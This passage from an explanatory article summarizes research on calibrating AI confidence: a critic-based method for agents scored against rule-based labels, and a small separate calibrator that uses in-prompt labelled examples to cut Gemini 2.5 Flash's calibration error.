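Across four benchmarks and three critics, the method always had the best or equal-best ECE, Brier score and AUROC. It comes closest to learning without labels, since the marks come from a model shown how the task went. Those marks can be wrong, but Zeng and colleagues scored the final estimates against separate rule-based labels, so the results don't just measure agreement between the critic and the model that marked its past actions. Agents are a favorable case because an action often produces visible evidence of success or failure, while a wrong answer to a trivia question usually doesn't.

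A separate program may make better use of a record of past results than the model does. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) treats the labelled examples in a prompt as a test set. The model's token probabilities show what it would have predicted for each example, and a program can compare those predictions with the labels. As Dhar's group added more examples, the models' accuracy generally rose, but their ECE moved erratically. The group then used a separate calibrator with only 0.61 million parameters, trained on other models and tasks, to set the confidence for the new answer from the sequence of correct and incorrect predictions. With randomly chosen examples, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average ECE from 12.2% to 4.5%, using only examples already in the prompt and without changing Gemini. The method needs token probabilities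 and so far covers only classification.
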